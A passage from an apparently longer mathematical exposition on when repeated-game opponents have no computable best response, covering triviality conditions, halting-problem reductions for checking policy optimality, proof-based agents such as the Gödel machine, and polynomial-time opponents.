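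The search also needs the opponent's code, because it runs the opponent many times from the start, and a player in the actual game cannot take an action back. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and the player knows only that its opponent either always cooperates or cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever. The two opponents behave identically until the player defects. The best response to the first is to defect from the start, which earns 4, while the best response to the second is never to defect, which earns 3. Any deterministic strategy earns at least 0.65 less than the best response against one of the two, regardless of when or whether it defects. This is also true of uncomputable strategies, so the loss is not due to limits on computability.

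A player without the code might instead rely on a belief about the opponent. Nachbar points out that the search still works if a program can generate the belief as a list of strategy programs with their probabilities. After each history, the player updates the probabilities approximately and looks for a good reply over a long horizon. But no program can generate a list of strategy programs that includes every computable strategy, so such a belief always omits some computable opponents. In some games, including matching pennies, a belief that includes every computable opponent has no computable uniform ε-best response when ε is small.

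Learning from play does not remove the problem either, because no rule for predicting the next action succeeds against every opponent. Nachbar's argument uses an opponent that always takes whichever action the rule gives the lower probability, or either action if the two are equal. The predicted probabilities are then off by at least one half in every round. If a program can compute the rule's predictions as exact fractions, a program can also play this opponent's strategy.

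The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether a best response must be exact. For a player who has the opponent's code and will accept a small loss, the search restores the closure that Nachbar and Zame were looking for, since one Turing machine can find a near-optimal strategy and another can carry it out. Equilibrium theory usually requires exact best responses, so closure still fails there, even if the difference in payoff is tiny. In the equilibria that Nachbar and Zame construct, one player's strategy is computable but the other player has no computable best response.

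## Which games allow an opponent with no computable best response

Knoblauch's theorem concerns the prisoner's dilemma, and Nachbar and Zame proved theirs only for games that meet certain sufficient conditions. Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which two-player games have a computable opponent with no computable best response when payoffs are long-run averages. Their result appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2023. Comparing two numbers from the player's payoff table is enough to decide whether a game has such an opponent. A stricter condition, which also involves the opponent's payoffs, determines whether that opponent can be part of an equilibrium.

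### Trivial games

An opponent can enforce its tests only if it has some way to hurt the player. The comparison therefore uses the player's highest payoff anywhere in the stage game, *M*, and the minmax payoff, *m*. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who replies optimally in each round. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the player's payoff when the player takes action *a* and the opponent takes action *b*, then

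$$M=\max_{a,\,b}\,u(a,b),\qquad m=\min_{b}\,\max_{a}\,u(a,b).$$

Dargaj and Simonsen call a game trivial for the player if *M* = *m*. The player then has a reply worth *M* to each of the opponent's actions, so knowing the opponent's next action is enough to guarantee a payoff of *M*.

Rock-paper-scissors is trivial in this sense. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then *M* is 1, and *m* is also 1 because every action loses to some other action. Against a computable opponent, a program can win every round by running the opponent's code on the history so far to find its next action, then playing the action that beats it. The same method earns *M* in every round of any trivial game, so it is a best response under both discounting and the long-run average.

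The method depends on the opponent being deterministic. If the opponent chose among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the player would average 0 whatever it did, and could not predict the opponent's next action from its code. The theorem covers only deterministic strategies, which is why *m* is calculated from single actions.

In every other game, the opponent has at least one action that keeps the player below *M*. If the player also has at least two actions, the testing opponent works with small changes. It normally plays an action that lets the player earn *M*, but switches permanently to a minmax action once it discovers a wrong answer. Any two of the player's actions can serve as the answers. The tests are as rare as before, so a player who passes them all averages *M*.

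The table gives the payoffs in three non-trivial games, with the player's payoff first. In both Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, each player always does better by defecting, but in Deadlock both players also prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Stag Hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both hunt it (cooperate), and either can settle for hunting a hare instead (defect).

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Stag Hunt |
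|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Only the player defects | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Deadlock, the player can get 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, so *M* is 3 and *m* is 2. In Stag Hunt, *M* is 3 and *m* is 1. Finding the player's best payoff against each of the opponent's actions takes one pass through the payoff table, so the time required is proportional to the number of entries. The game is trivial exactly when these best payoffs are all equal.

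The difference between *M* and *m* is also the most that a player can lose, on average per round, by being restricted to programs. Against the testing opponent, a best response averages *M* and no program averages more than *m*. No computable opponent can cause a larger loss, because a program that predicts the opponent's action and replies optimally earns at least *m* in every round. The greatest loss is therefore 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in Stag Hunt, 1 in Deadlock and 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

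A small change in the payoffs can make a trivial game non-trivial. If the player gets 1.01 for beating scissors with rock and all other payoffs stay the same, then *M* is 1.01 and *m* is still 1, so some computable opponent has no computable best response. But a program that wins every round falls at most 0.01 short of the optimum. Non-triviality therefore shows that a loss is possible, but not that it is large.

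### A correction to the 2020 theorem

The theorem as stated in 2020 needs a small correction, because it covers every non-trivial game, including games in which the player has only one action. Suppose the player has one action and the opponent has two, which give the player payoffs of 4 and 1. Then *M* is 4 and *m* is 1, so the game is non-trivial. But the player's only strategy is computable and is a best response to every opponent.

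The other problem is that the two test actions in the general construction can be the same, as they are in the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock. They differ in Stag Hunt, where the player's best reply to each action is to match it.

Both problems are fixed if the theorem requires the player to have at least two actions and the opponent uses two different actions as answers. The corrected theorem is that a computable opponent with no computable best response exists exactly when the game is non-trivial for the player and the player has at least two actions. Dargaj and Simonsen already make both changes in their proof for equilibria.

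### The opponent's own interests

The triviality test does not depend on the opponent's payoffs, so a self-interested opponent might not play the strategies that the test allows. When the testing opponent in the prisoner's dilemma meets a best response, it cooperates forever while the player defects in almost every round. The opponent averages 0, although it could get at least 1 by always defecting. In Deadlock it also averages 0, but it could get at least 2 by always defecting.

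This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about rational play from the triviality test. If no sensible opponent would use a strategy, it may not matter much that the strategy has no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen accept this objection and look for opponents whose strategies belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

A repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the opponent's strategy is computable but has no computable best response if and only if the player has at least two actions and some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player a payoff strictly greater than *m*.

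To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no equilibrium pays the player more than *m*. Every equilibrium pays at least *m*, because the player could earn that much by replying optimally in each round. So in any equilibrium where the opponent's strategy is computable, the player's best response earns exactly *m*. A program that predicts each of the opponent's actions and replies optimally earns at least as much, so it is also a best response.

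### Equilibria built from a cycle and a threat

The proof that the condition is sufficient starts from a folk theorem, which describes the payoffs that equilibria of a repeated game can produce. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, divide the theorem for average payoffs into two parts. First, every equilibrium gives each player at least its minmax payoff. Second, if a pair of payoffs gives each player at least its minmax payoff, and the players can reach that pair by playing the outcomes of the stage game in fixed rational proportions, then some equilibrium produces it.

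For example, suppose the target in the prisoner's dilemma is an average of 3.25 for the player and 2.25 for the opponent. The players can repeat a four-round cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds, then the player defects while the opponent cooperates. This gives the player (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25 and the opponent (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25. If either player departs from the cycle, the other defects forever, which limits the one who departed to at most 1 per round. Neither can gain by departing, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

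Dargaj and Simonsen also observe that both strategies are computable, because each player needs only a table of the actions in one cycle and a way to compare the history with it. The proof can therefore start from two ordinary programs and make the player's task uncomputable by adding tests.

### Adding tests to an equilibrium

The construction starts with an equilibrium of this kind in which the player's payoff is more than *m*. The modified opponent uses each round whose number is a power of two as a test, with any two different actions of the player as the possible answers. In all other rounds, the players continue with the original equilibrium.

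Each player must also ignore the test rounds when checking whether the other has kept to the cycle. Otherwise, the opponent could treat a correct answer as a departure from the cycle and punish the player. Each strategy therefore replaces the actions recorded in test rounds with those the original equilibrium prescribed, and continues from this edited history. The opponent checks the answers separately against the real history, and plays a minmax action forever if it finds a wrong one.

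The simplest case in the prisoner's dilemma starts from an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate and punish any departure by defecting forever. In the modified version, the player defects in round 2ⁿ if program *n* is in B and still cooperates in all other rounds. The opponent always cooperates, and both players average 3. If the player gives a wrong answer about a program that halts, its average eventually falls to at most 1, so it has no reason to do so. The opponent has no reason to stop cooperating, because the player would then defect forever.

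The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other. As with the testing opponent, no program can play a best response, and every program averages at most 1, while the equilibrium strategy averages 3.

### Punishments that end

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the opponent would not want to carry out. In some games, punishing the player forever for failing a test would leave the opponent worse off than forgiving the failure. Subgame perfection excludes such threats because it requires equilibrium play after every history, including those in which the player has just failed a test.

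Dargaj and Simonsen deal with this by making each punishment finite. If the opponent discovers a wrong answer in round *T*, it punishes the player until round *T*² and then returns to the equilibrium. A finite punishment does not change the opponent's long-run average payoff, so the opponent gains nothing by skipping it.

The punishment lasts long enough to outweigh everything the player earned before it. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the opponent discovers a mistake in round 100 and punishes the player until round 10,000. Even if the player earned 4 in each of the first 100 rounds, its average at the end of the punishment is at most

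$$\frac{100\times 4+9{,}900\times 1}{10{,}000}=1.03.$$

For a mistake discovered in round 1,000, the corresponding figure is 1.003. The average may rise again between punishments, possibly to nearly 3. But if the opponent keeps discovering new mistakes, the average keeps returning to about 1 or less. The limit inferior depends on these low points, so the player's long-run average is at most 1. The argument would not work for a criterion that used the high points.

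When each punishment is finite, a best response can fail some tests, because the player loses nothing in the long run from a finite number of mistakes. This does not help a program, because every program still makes infinitely many mistakes, so the opponent keeps starting new punishments.

The condition for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is consequently the same as for a Nash equilibrium. Requiring credible threats does not exclude any further games.

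### Checking the condition

The condition refers to the equilibria of an infinitely repeated game, but the folk theorem makes it possible to check it from the stage game's payoff table. Each outcome of the stage game can be plotted as a point, with the player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the opponent's on the vertical axis. The average payoffs that the players can reach by mixing outcomes form the smallest convex polygon containing these points. If the player has at least two actions, the condition holds exactly when some point in this polygon gives each player at least its minmax payoff and gives the player more than *m*.

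Dargaj and Simonsen show that standard geometric algorithms can do this in time proportional to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of entries in the payoff table. They expect any similar characterisation for more than two players to be much harder to check.

| Game | *M* | *m* | Player's highest equilibrium payoff | Opponent with no computable best response | Such an opponent in an equilibrium |
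|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 1 | No equilibrium | No | No |
| Deadlock | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 3⅔ | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. In such an equilibrium, each player could switch to a strategy that predicts the other's actions and wins every round. Each player's average payoff would therefore have to be at least 1 already, but the two payoffs always add up to 0.

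In Deadlock, the only point left in the region is the one where both players get 2. The player could average more than 2 only if the opponent cooperated in some rounds. The opponent would then lose at least two tenths of a point for every extra tenth the player gained, which would leave it below its minmax payoff. "Always defect" is therefore a best response for the player in any equilibrium. The problematic tests in Deadlock require an opponent that acts against its own interests.

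In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent will accept any average payoff of at least 1. It gives up three points for each point the player earns above 3, so the player can get up to 3⅔ in an equilibrium. A program can therefore lose at most 2⅔ points in an equilibrium, slightly less than the 3 it can lose when the opponent's interests do not matter.

A game can allow an opponent with no computable best response even when the players have no conflict of interest, as in Stag Hunt. Hunting the stag together gives both players their highest payoff and is an equilibrium even in a single round. But the repeated game also has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the opponent sets tests that no program can pass.

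These equilibria answer the objection that only an irrational opponent would play such a strategy. They do not give the opponent a reason to choose it, because the opponent averages exactly the same in the original equilibrium without tests. They also pair the opponent with a player whose strategy is uncomputable. If the player is a program, the tests can hurt the opponent as well as the player. For example, when the version of the opponent that punishes forever meets tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat cooperates in every test until it gives a wrong answer that the opponent discovers. Both players then defect forever and average 1 each, whereas they would average 3 each without the tests.

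### The condition for discounted games

In 2022, Dargaj and Simonsen published in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation* a corresponding result for discounted payoffs. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game to have, at all discount factors above some threshold, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one player's strategy is computable but has no computable best response. The condition again compares the payoffs of an equilibrium of the repeated game with the minmax payoffs of the stage game. A program can check it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

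The restriction to high discount factors is needed because threats of future punishment have little effect on an impatient player. For example, the prisoner's dilemma meets the condition for the long-run average but has no such equilibrium when the discount factor δ is 1/4 or less, since the player can then always defect.

Parts of the argument for the long-run average carry over to any discount factor. In a trivial game, a program can still earn *M* in every round. If an equilibrium gives the player only *m*, a program that replies optimally in each round is still a best response. In Deadlock, the discounted payoffs also lie in the polygon, and the point where both players get 2 is still the only one available. Deadlock therefore has no equilibrium under discounting in which the opponent's strategy has no computable best response.

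Adding tests to an equilibrium is harder under discounting, because the payoffs after the two answers must balance exactly in infinitely many cases, as they did with the repaying opponent. Under the long-run average, the payoffs after any two answers balance automatically if the tests are rare enough.

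## Checking a given policy against a known opponent

For any computable opponent in rock-paper-scissors, there is a program that wins every round. But no program can correctly determine, for every possible policy, whether that policy wins every round against the opponent. Checking whether a policy is optimal is unsolvable in almost every game.

A checker is a program that reads an opponent and a policy, both of which always return an action, and reports whether the policy is a best response to that opponent. The game is the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9 unless stated otherwise. The two reductions below are standard applications of the halting problem, derived here rather than taken from published theorems about repeated games.

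### Two reductions from the halting problem

A reduction turns every instance of a problem known to be unsolvable into an instance of another problem, which must then be unsolvable too. Both reductions here start from the problem of deciding whether a program M halts on its own index. One makes M part of the opponent, and the other makes it part of the policy.

The late cooperator is an opponent that runs M for one more step after each round. It defects until M halts, then cooperates until the player next defects, and then defects forever. The policy to be checked is "always defect".

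If M never halts, the opponent defects in every round, and the player does best by always defecting too, which earns 1 per round. If M halts, the opponent eventually starts cooperating, and from that round on it acts like the opponent that punishes a first defection forever. Permanent cooperation from then on is worth 3, while "always defect" is worth only 1.3. "Always defect" is therefore a best response exactly when M never halts. A checker that was right about this policy against every late cooperator would decide the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

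The lapsing policy runs M itself, and the opponent now always defects. In each round, the policy runs the next step of M and then defects, cooperating only in the round when M halts. If M never halts, the policy always defects, which is optimal. If M halts, the policy earns 0 instead of 1 in that round, so it is not optimal. Again, the policy is a best response if and only if M never halts.

This opponent is as simple as an opponent can be, and the checker knows everything about it. The difficulty comes entirely from the policy's code, so an agent that inspects its own program faces it too. Suppose, for example, that M goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The lapsing policy is then optimal if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so an agent running this policy can't tell from its code whether it is playing optimally unless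 it can settle the conjecture.

The lapsing policy works in any stage game in which some action of the opponent has a better and a worse reply. In games where only the opponent's action affects the player's payoff in the same round, the opponent can play an action that is good for the player until the player uses some particular action, and a worse one forever after, so a lapse again reduces the player's payoff. Checking is therefore undecidable in every game in which the player has at least two actions and its payoffs are not all the same. This holds for both trivial and non-trivial games, although that distinction determines whether a computable best response can fail to exist.

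### Refutation without confirmation

Although no program can confirm optimality in general, a program can expose every suboptimal policy. Let $U$ be the policy's discounted payoff and $V$ the best attainable one. After simulating $T$ rounds, the checker knows the policy's discounted total so far, $S_T$. By trying every sequence of actions it also knows the highest total that any player could have reached by then, $B_T$. The remaining rounds add at least 0 and at most 4δ^T to either total, so

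$$S_T\le U\le S_T+4\delta^T,\qquad B_T\le V\le B_T+4\delta^T .$$

If $B_T > S_T + 4\delta^T$ for some $T$, the policy is suboptimal. Conversely, if the policy falls short of the optimum by $g > 0$, the inequality holds once $T$ is large enough that $8\delta^T < g$. A program that checks the inequality for $T = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and stops when it holds therefore halts exactly when the policy is suboptimal.

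The table shows how large the shortfall is in the two reductions, and after how many simulated rounds the comparison reveals it.

| M halts on step | Shortfall of "always defect" against the late cooperator | Revealed after | Shortfall of the lapsing policy | Revealed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 22 rounds | 0.039 | 45 rounds |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 112 rounds | 0.000003 | 135 rounds |
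| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1,012 rounds | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 1,035 rounds |

If M halts, the comparison always succeeds 12 rounds later in one case and 35 rounds later in the other. But no checker can compute, for every M, a time by which M must halt if it halts at all, because running M until that time would solve the halting problem. A million rounds without a gap therefore do not show that the policy is optimal, since M may halt on the next step.

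Suboptimality is thus semi-decidable, but optimality is not, since optimality would be decidable if both were semi-decidable. As with ties between two actions, the difficulty is that a program can calculate the shortfall $V-U$ to any accuracy but cannot always tell whether it is exactly zero.

### A check with a margin of error

A program can solve an approximate version of the checking problem. For any ε above zero, it can always correctly report either "within 2ε of optimal" or "not within ε of optimal". It chooses $T$ large enough that 4δ^T is at most ε/2, so that $B_T-S_T$ differs from the true shortfall by at most ε/2. It reports "within 2ε of optimal" if $B_T-S_T$ is at most 1.5ε, and "not within ε of optimal" otherwise.

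For ε = 0.01, the check takes 64 rounds, while finding a strategy within 0.01 of the optimum takes 57. The seven extra rounds multiply the number of sequences by 128, and a computer that tries a billion sequences per second would need about 585 years to try all the 64-round sequences.

The two reports have to overlap. If the shortfall is between ε and 2ε, both are true and the program may give either. A program that separated "within ε" from "not within ε" would have to solve the original problem. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the opponent always defects. Let the policy cooperate in round 1, which lowers its payoff by exactly 0.1, and then start running M and behave like the lapsing policy. It is within 0.1 of the optimum if and only if M never halts.

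With ε = 0.01, every lapsing policy whose M runs for more than 22 steps gets the report "within 0.02". The report is the same whether or not M eventually halts, so it can't be used to solve the halting problem. For most purposes, the agent has no reason to care whether M halts.

A bigger weakness is that this check measures the shortfall from round 1. If M halts on step 100, "always defect" passes against the late cooperator because its shortfall is only 0.000045, but from round 101 it earns 1.3 when 3 is available. An agent can guard against this by repeating the check before every round, using only the remaining payoffs. When the late cooperator is 42 rounds away from cooperating, the shortfall from that point on already exceeds 0.02, so the check must report "not within 0.01" while the agent still has time to change its policy.

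No program can run all of these checks in advance. Against the late cooperator, the largest shortfall of "always defect", measured from any later round, is 0 if M never halts and 1.7 if it does. A program that could estimate this shortfall to within half a point could therefore solve the halting problem. An agent can check whether a policy is approximately optimal from the present round, but not whether it will remain so in every future round.

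### Why the long-run average is harder to check

Under the long-run average, the margin of error no longer helps, even in round 1. Against the late cooperator, "always defect" averages 1, while the best possible average is 1 if M never halts and 3 if it does. The shortfall is therefore either 0 or 2, and play before M halts does not indicate which.

Suboptimal policies can also go undetected forever. Suppose that the opponent always defects and the policy cooperates until M halts, then always defects. The policy averages 1 if M halts and 0 if M runs forever, so it is suboptimal exactly when M never halts. No program halts for exactly those M that never halt, so neither optimality nor suboptimality is semi-decidable under the long-run average. The lapsing policy's one bad round does not affect its optimality here, because it leaves the average unchanged.

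No program can decide in general whether a policy is optimal against a known opponent, even if it is given correct answers to all halting questions. Against an opponent that always defects, a policy can run a program *e* on every possible input, a few steps at a time. The policy normally defects too, but each time it finds another input on which *e* halts, it cooperates for as many rounds as the game has already lasted, which lowers its average payoff to one half or less. If *e* halts on only finitely many inputs, these episodes stop and the average recovers to 1; otherwise, it keeps falling back to one half or below. The policy is therefore optimal exactly if *e* halts on finitely many inputs, and by a standard result of computability theory, no program can decide this even with those answers.

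Finite play can show that a policy is suboptimal if the policy comes with a guarantee about its rate of convergence. Fortnow and Whang study strategies for which, after a number of rounds that depends on ε and on the size of the opponent's program, the player's average payoff is never more than ε below its final value. They introduce this condition so that a player cannot take unreasonably long to start playing well. After that many rounds, a checker knows that the policy's long-run payoff is at most ε above its current average. If the best attainable average is known to be 1 and the policy has averaged 0.8 after enough rounds for ε = 0.1, its long-run payoff is at most 0.9, so it is suboptimal. The checker has to assume the guarantee holds, because no finite stretch of play can confirm it.

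### Proofs as certificates

A checker that cannot decide every case can still accept policies that come with a proof of optimality, and many policies have one. For example, at δ = 0.9, comparing 3 with 1.3 proves that "always cooperate" is optimal against the opponent that punishes a first defection forever. Whoever proposes the policy must do the hard work of finding the proof, but if it is written in a formal theory, with fixed axioms and rules of inference, a program can verify it line by line.

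No sound theory, meaning one that proves only true statements, can prove the optimality of every optimal policy. If one could, a checker could search through its proofs while running the comparison of $B_T$ with $S_T$. The proof search would eventually stop if the policy were optimal, and the comparison would eventually stop if it were suboptimal. The checker could then decide whether any given policy is optimal, which no algorithm can do.

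Given a sound theory that includes elementary arithmetic, one can write down an optimal policy that the theory cannot prove optimal. Let M search through all the theory's proofs and halt if it finds a contradiction. The lapsing policy built from this M is optimal exactly if the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the policy is optimal. Most mathematicians believe that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, so they have good reason to believe that the policy built from those axioms is optimal. Proving it would require stronger axioms, and the stronger theory could not prove the optimality of some other policy.

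In this example, the proof is missing because of how the policy is written, not how it behaves. The policy in fact always defects, and a program written as "always defect" has a one-line proof of optimality against the same opponent. An agent that is free to choose its policy can therefore choose the program with the proof.

Sometimes a sound theory cannot prove any policy optimal. Consider the earlier family of opponents that test the player once, in round 1, under the long-run average. No program can compute a best response from the code of every opponent in this family. If the theory proved some policy optimal against each of them, a program could find that policy by searching through the proofs. So for some of these opponents, the theory proves no policy optimal, even though one of two trivial policies is optimal.

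### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that changes its own code only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement. The agent starts with a policy, usually a suboptimal one, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and the utility it is supposed to maximize. The search looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it at a stated time gives higher utility than keeping the current code. If the search finds both before that time, the agent runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof search.

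Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that it is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The utility of continuing already accounts for any better program that the search would find later. This does not show that the new program is a best response, because switching is compared only with what this machine would otherwise do, given its axioms and search method. The comparison excludes better programs that the search would never find.

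Suppose such a machine plays against the late cooperator with the initial policy "always defect", and that computation itself does not reduce its payoff. If M halts, a record of its run proves that cooperating afterwards is better. But the machine has to find this proof before the round in which the opponent first cooperates, because defecting in that round triggers permanent punishment. Schmidhuber's search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program that produces the proof, but if programs are strings of bits and the fastest one is 100 bits long, that factor is about 10³⁰.

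Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which switches when it can prove that the change will not make things worse. The policy "defect until M halts, then cooperate" is a best response to the late cooperator whether or not M halts, and the proof is short. The relaxed machine can therefore adopt this policy at once, whereas under the stricter rule it would first have to prove that M halts.

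If M never halts, a machine with the stricter rule keeps "always defect", which is optimal, and searches forever for an improvement. It never establishes that none exists, because an unsuccessful search looks the same when an improvement exists but its proof is very long.

With discounted payoffs and a known opponent, whenever one policy earns strictly more than another, this can at least be proved by the same finite comparison that exposes suboptimal policies. This is not true of the long-run average. Suppose M again searches for a contradiction in a sound theory, and consider the policy that cooperates until M halts and then always defects, against an opponent that always defects. Since M never halts, this policy averages 0, while "always defect" would average 1. But to prove that any policy does better than this one, the theory would have to prove that M never halts, and so prove its own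 consistency, which it cannot do. A rule that replaces a policy only on a proof of strict improvement would therefore keep this one forever. The relaxed rule would eventually replace it, because "always defect" is provably no worse.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any. He argues that this should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much without a proof either. That argument seems hasty, since people regularly act on mathematical beliefs for which they have good evidence but no proof. His axioms do allow for uncertainty, but mainly about the environment and the hardware. His stronger reply is that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. In a game with a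 known last round, the brute-force search determines whether a policy is optimal.

Schmidhuber describes a related design, Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which first searches all proofs of length up to L and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. The proofs establish a guaranteed minimum payoff instead of comparing policies, and such a minimum is often easier to prove than optimality. The initial search takes time proportional to L·2^L, and each cycle takes time proportional to t·2^l, where l is the maximum program length and t is the maximum number of steps each program can run.

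### When finding is easy and checking is not

A single program can find a best response to every late cooperator. It reads M from the opponent's code and returns the policy "defect until M halts, then cooperate". But no program can decide, for every late cooperator, whether "always defect" is a best response. Knowing a best response does not help, because the checker must still determine whether the two policies earn exactly the same payoff.

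A reliable way to check whether a policy is a best response often makes it possible to find one. If a program can list candidate policies that must include a best response, it can check them one by one and stop at the first that passes. So if a program can produce such a list but no program can find a best response, as with the opponents that test the player once, no program can reliably check for one either.

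*Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (Tashiro, 1997) seems at first to give an example in which a program can check whether a reply is best but cannot always find the best reply. The game has only one round, but each player chooses among all the natural numbers. Player 1 picks *x*, and player 2 sees *x* and picks *y*. Each player tries to minimize a cost. Player 2's cost is *x* if *y* encodes a complete halting run of program *x* on its own index, and *x* + *y* + 1 otherwise. Player 1's cost has the same form with the roles reversed. Player 2's best reply is a number that encodes such a run if one exists, and 0 if none does, so a program that always gave the best reply would solve the halting problem.

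Nevertheless, an algorithm can decide whether any given pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium. A reply of 0 to a nonzero number *x* is best only if program *x* never halts, but the algorithm does not have to decide whether it halts. Player 1 would do better by switching to 0, so the pair is not an equilibrium either way. The pair (0, 0) is an equilibrium. For any other pair, the algorithm only has to verify that each number encodes a halting run of the program numbered by the other. The contrast between finding and checking is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm checks a pair of actions, whereas the uncomputable task is finding player 2's best reply to every *x*. If an algorithm could check player 2's reply alone, player 2 could find a best reply by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.

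Tashiro uses this argument in a companion paper, *Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions* (1997), where player 2 has a cost of 0 for playing a record of program *x* halting and 1 for anything else. If an algorithm could check whether a reply is best, player 2 could search for the first reply that passed and see whether it was such a record, which would reveal whether *x* halts. The proof therefore shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given *y* is a best reply to a given *x*. The theorem is worded as a claim about recognizing the outcome of one fixed solution, but a program could do that by storing the outcome, which is a single pair of numbers. The proof is close to the reductions above, in a game with one round and infinitely many actions.

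In 1997, Tashiro left open whether a game with computable payoffs could have an undecidable set of equilibria. Tashiro (2003), in *Computability of Nash Equilibrium*, constructed such a game. It has equilibria, but no algorithm can decide whether a given pair of actions is one, and no algorithm can list them all. Sofronidis (2004), in *Undecidability of the existence of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every game with partially computable payoffs, whether it has an equilibrium in pure actions.

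These difficulties disappear when the payoffs are simple enough. Tashiro shows that if player 2's cost is a polynomial with integer coefficients, a program can compute the best reply to every *x*, because it can calculate an upper bound on the values of *y* it needs to try. A checker for repeated games would need a comparable bound on how late a policy can make its first payoff-reducing mistake.

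## Opponents limited to polynomial time or finite memory

When both the policy and the opponent are finite automata, there is a bound on how many rounds need to be checked. If the policy has *p* states and the opponent has *n*, there are at most *pn* combinations of states. Play therefore starts to repeat itself within *pn* rounds, and any mistake must first occur by then. Limiting the opponent to polynomial time gives no such bound, because the opponent can still react to a mistake after any delay.

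### A polynomial-time opponent

A polynomial-time strategy's time limit grows with the length of the history, so in an infinite game it can eventually complete any computation. The testing opponent already runs in polynomial time this way, so limiting opponents to polynomial time does not rule out Knoblauch's result.

Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time opponent whose punishments end, unlike the testing opponent's. It plays in phases that double in length, with phase *m* lasting from round 2^m to round 2^(m+1) − 1. Within each phase, it either cooperates in every round or defects in every round.

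The choice depends on tests the player took earlier. Every pair (i, j) is assigned a whole number ⟨i, j⟩, and every triple (i, j, k) is assigned a whole number ⟨i, j, k⟩ larger than ⟨i, j⟩. Round 2^⟨i,j⟩ + 1 is test *j* about program *i*, and the player fails it by doing what program *i* would do after the same history. In phase ⟨i, j, k⟩, the opponent runs program *i* on that history for *k* steps. If the program takes exactly *k* steps to output the action the player took, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. Each value of *k* has its own phase, so if the program halts, one phase matches its running time.

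Some program *i* carries out the player's strategy if the strategy is computable, and the player then fails every test about program *i*. There are infinitely many of these tests, and each failure leads to a phase of defection. By the end of such a phase *m*, the player has earned at most 4 in each of the first 2^m − 1 rounds and at most 1 in each of the next 2^m, so its average is at most

$$\frac{4(2^m-1)+2^m}{2^{m+1}-1}<2.5 .$$

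The average keeps returning to this level or below, so no computable player's long-run average exceeds 2.5. An uncomputable player can do the opposite of program *i* in every test about program *i*, whenever that program halts, and defect in all other rounds. The opponent then always cooperates, and since the tests are rare, the player averages 4. The bound is 2.5 because the phases double in length. If each phase were much longer than all the earlier ones together, the bound would fall towards 1.

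The punishments come very late. If a player takes 1,000 steps to decide on its action in some test, the phase that punishes it is numbered 1,000 or higher, so it cannot begin before round 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits. This delay does not affect the long-run average.

### Forgiving the early rounds

An opponent that punishes an early action forever leaves the player no chance to learn from it. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies vengeful and define a more lenient standard of optimality to deal with them. A strategy is optimal after *k* rounds if it does at least as well as every strategy that produces the same first *k* rounds of play, so mistakes in those rounds do not count. It is eventually optimal if this holds for some *k*.

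By this standard, a program can play optimally against the testing opponent by always defecting. It soon gives a wrong answer about some program that halts. Any strategy that makes the same moves up to that point gives the same wrong answer, so it can't average more than 1, which is what always defecting earns.

Against the opponent with doubling phases, however, every program remains at least 1.5 short of the best continuation, no matter how long the grace period. This opponent punishes each failed test by defecting for one phase, so after any finite history only finitely many phases of punishment for past mistakes remain. An uncomputable player can still average 4 from that point on, while a program keeps failing tests and averages at most 2.5.

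No strategy is eventually optimal against Fortnow and Whang's opponent that rewards repeated waiting. In their simplified version, the player either waits or collects, and the opponent alone decides whether the player gets 0 or 1. The opponent keeps track of a promised average. A spell of *n* rounds of waiting raises this average by *n*/(*n* + 1) of a half if it is the first spell, by *n*/(*n* + 1) of a quarter if it is the second, and so on. The opponent gives the player 1 only after the player has collected, and only while the player's actual average is below the promised one. After any history, the player can still raise the promised average by waiting longer in some later spell.

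### What a player can learn about a finite automaton

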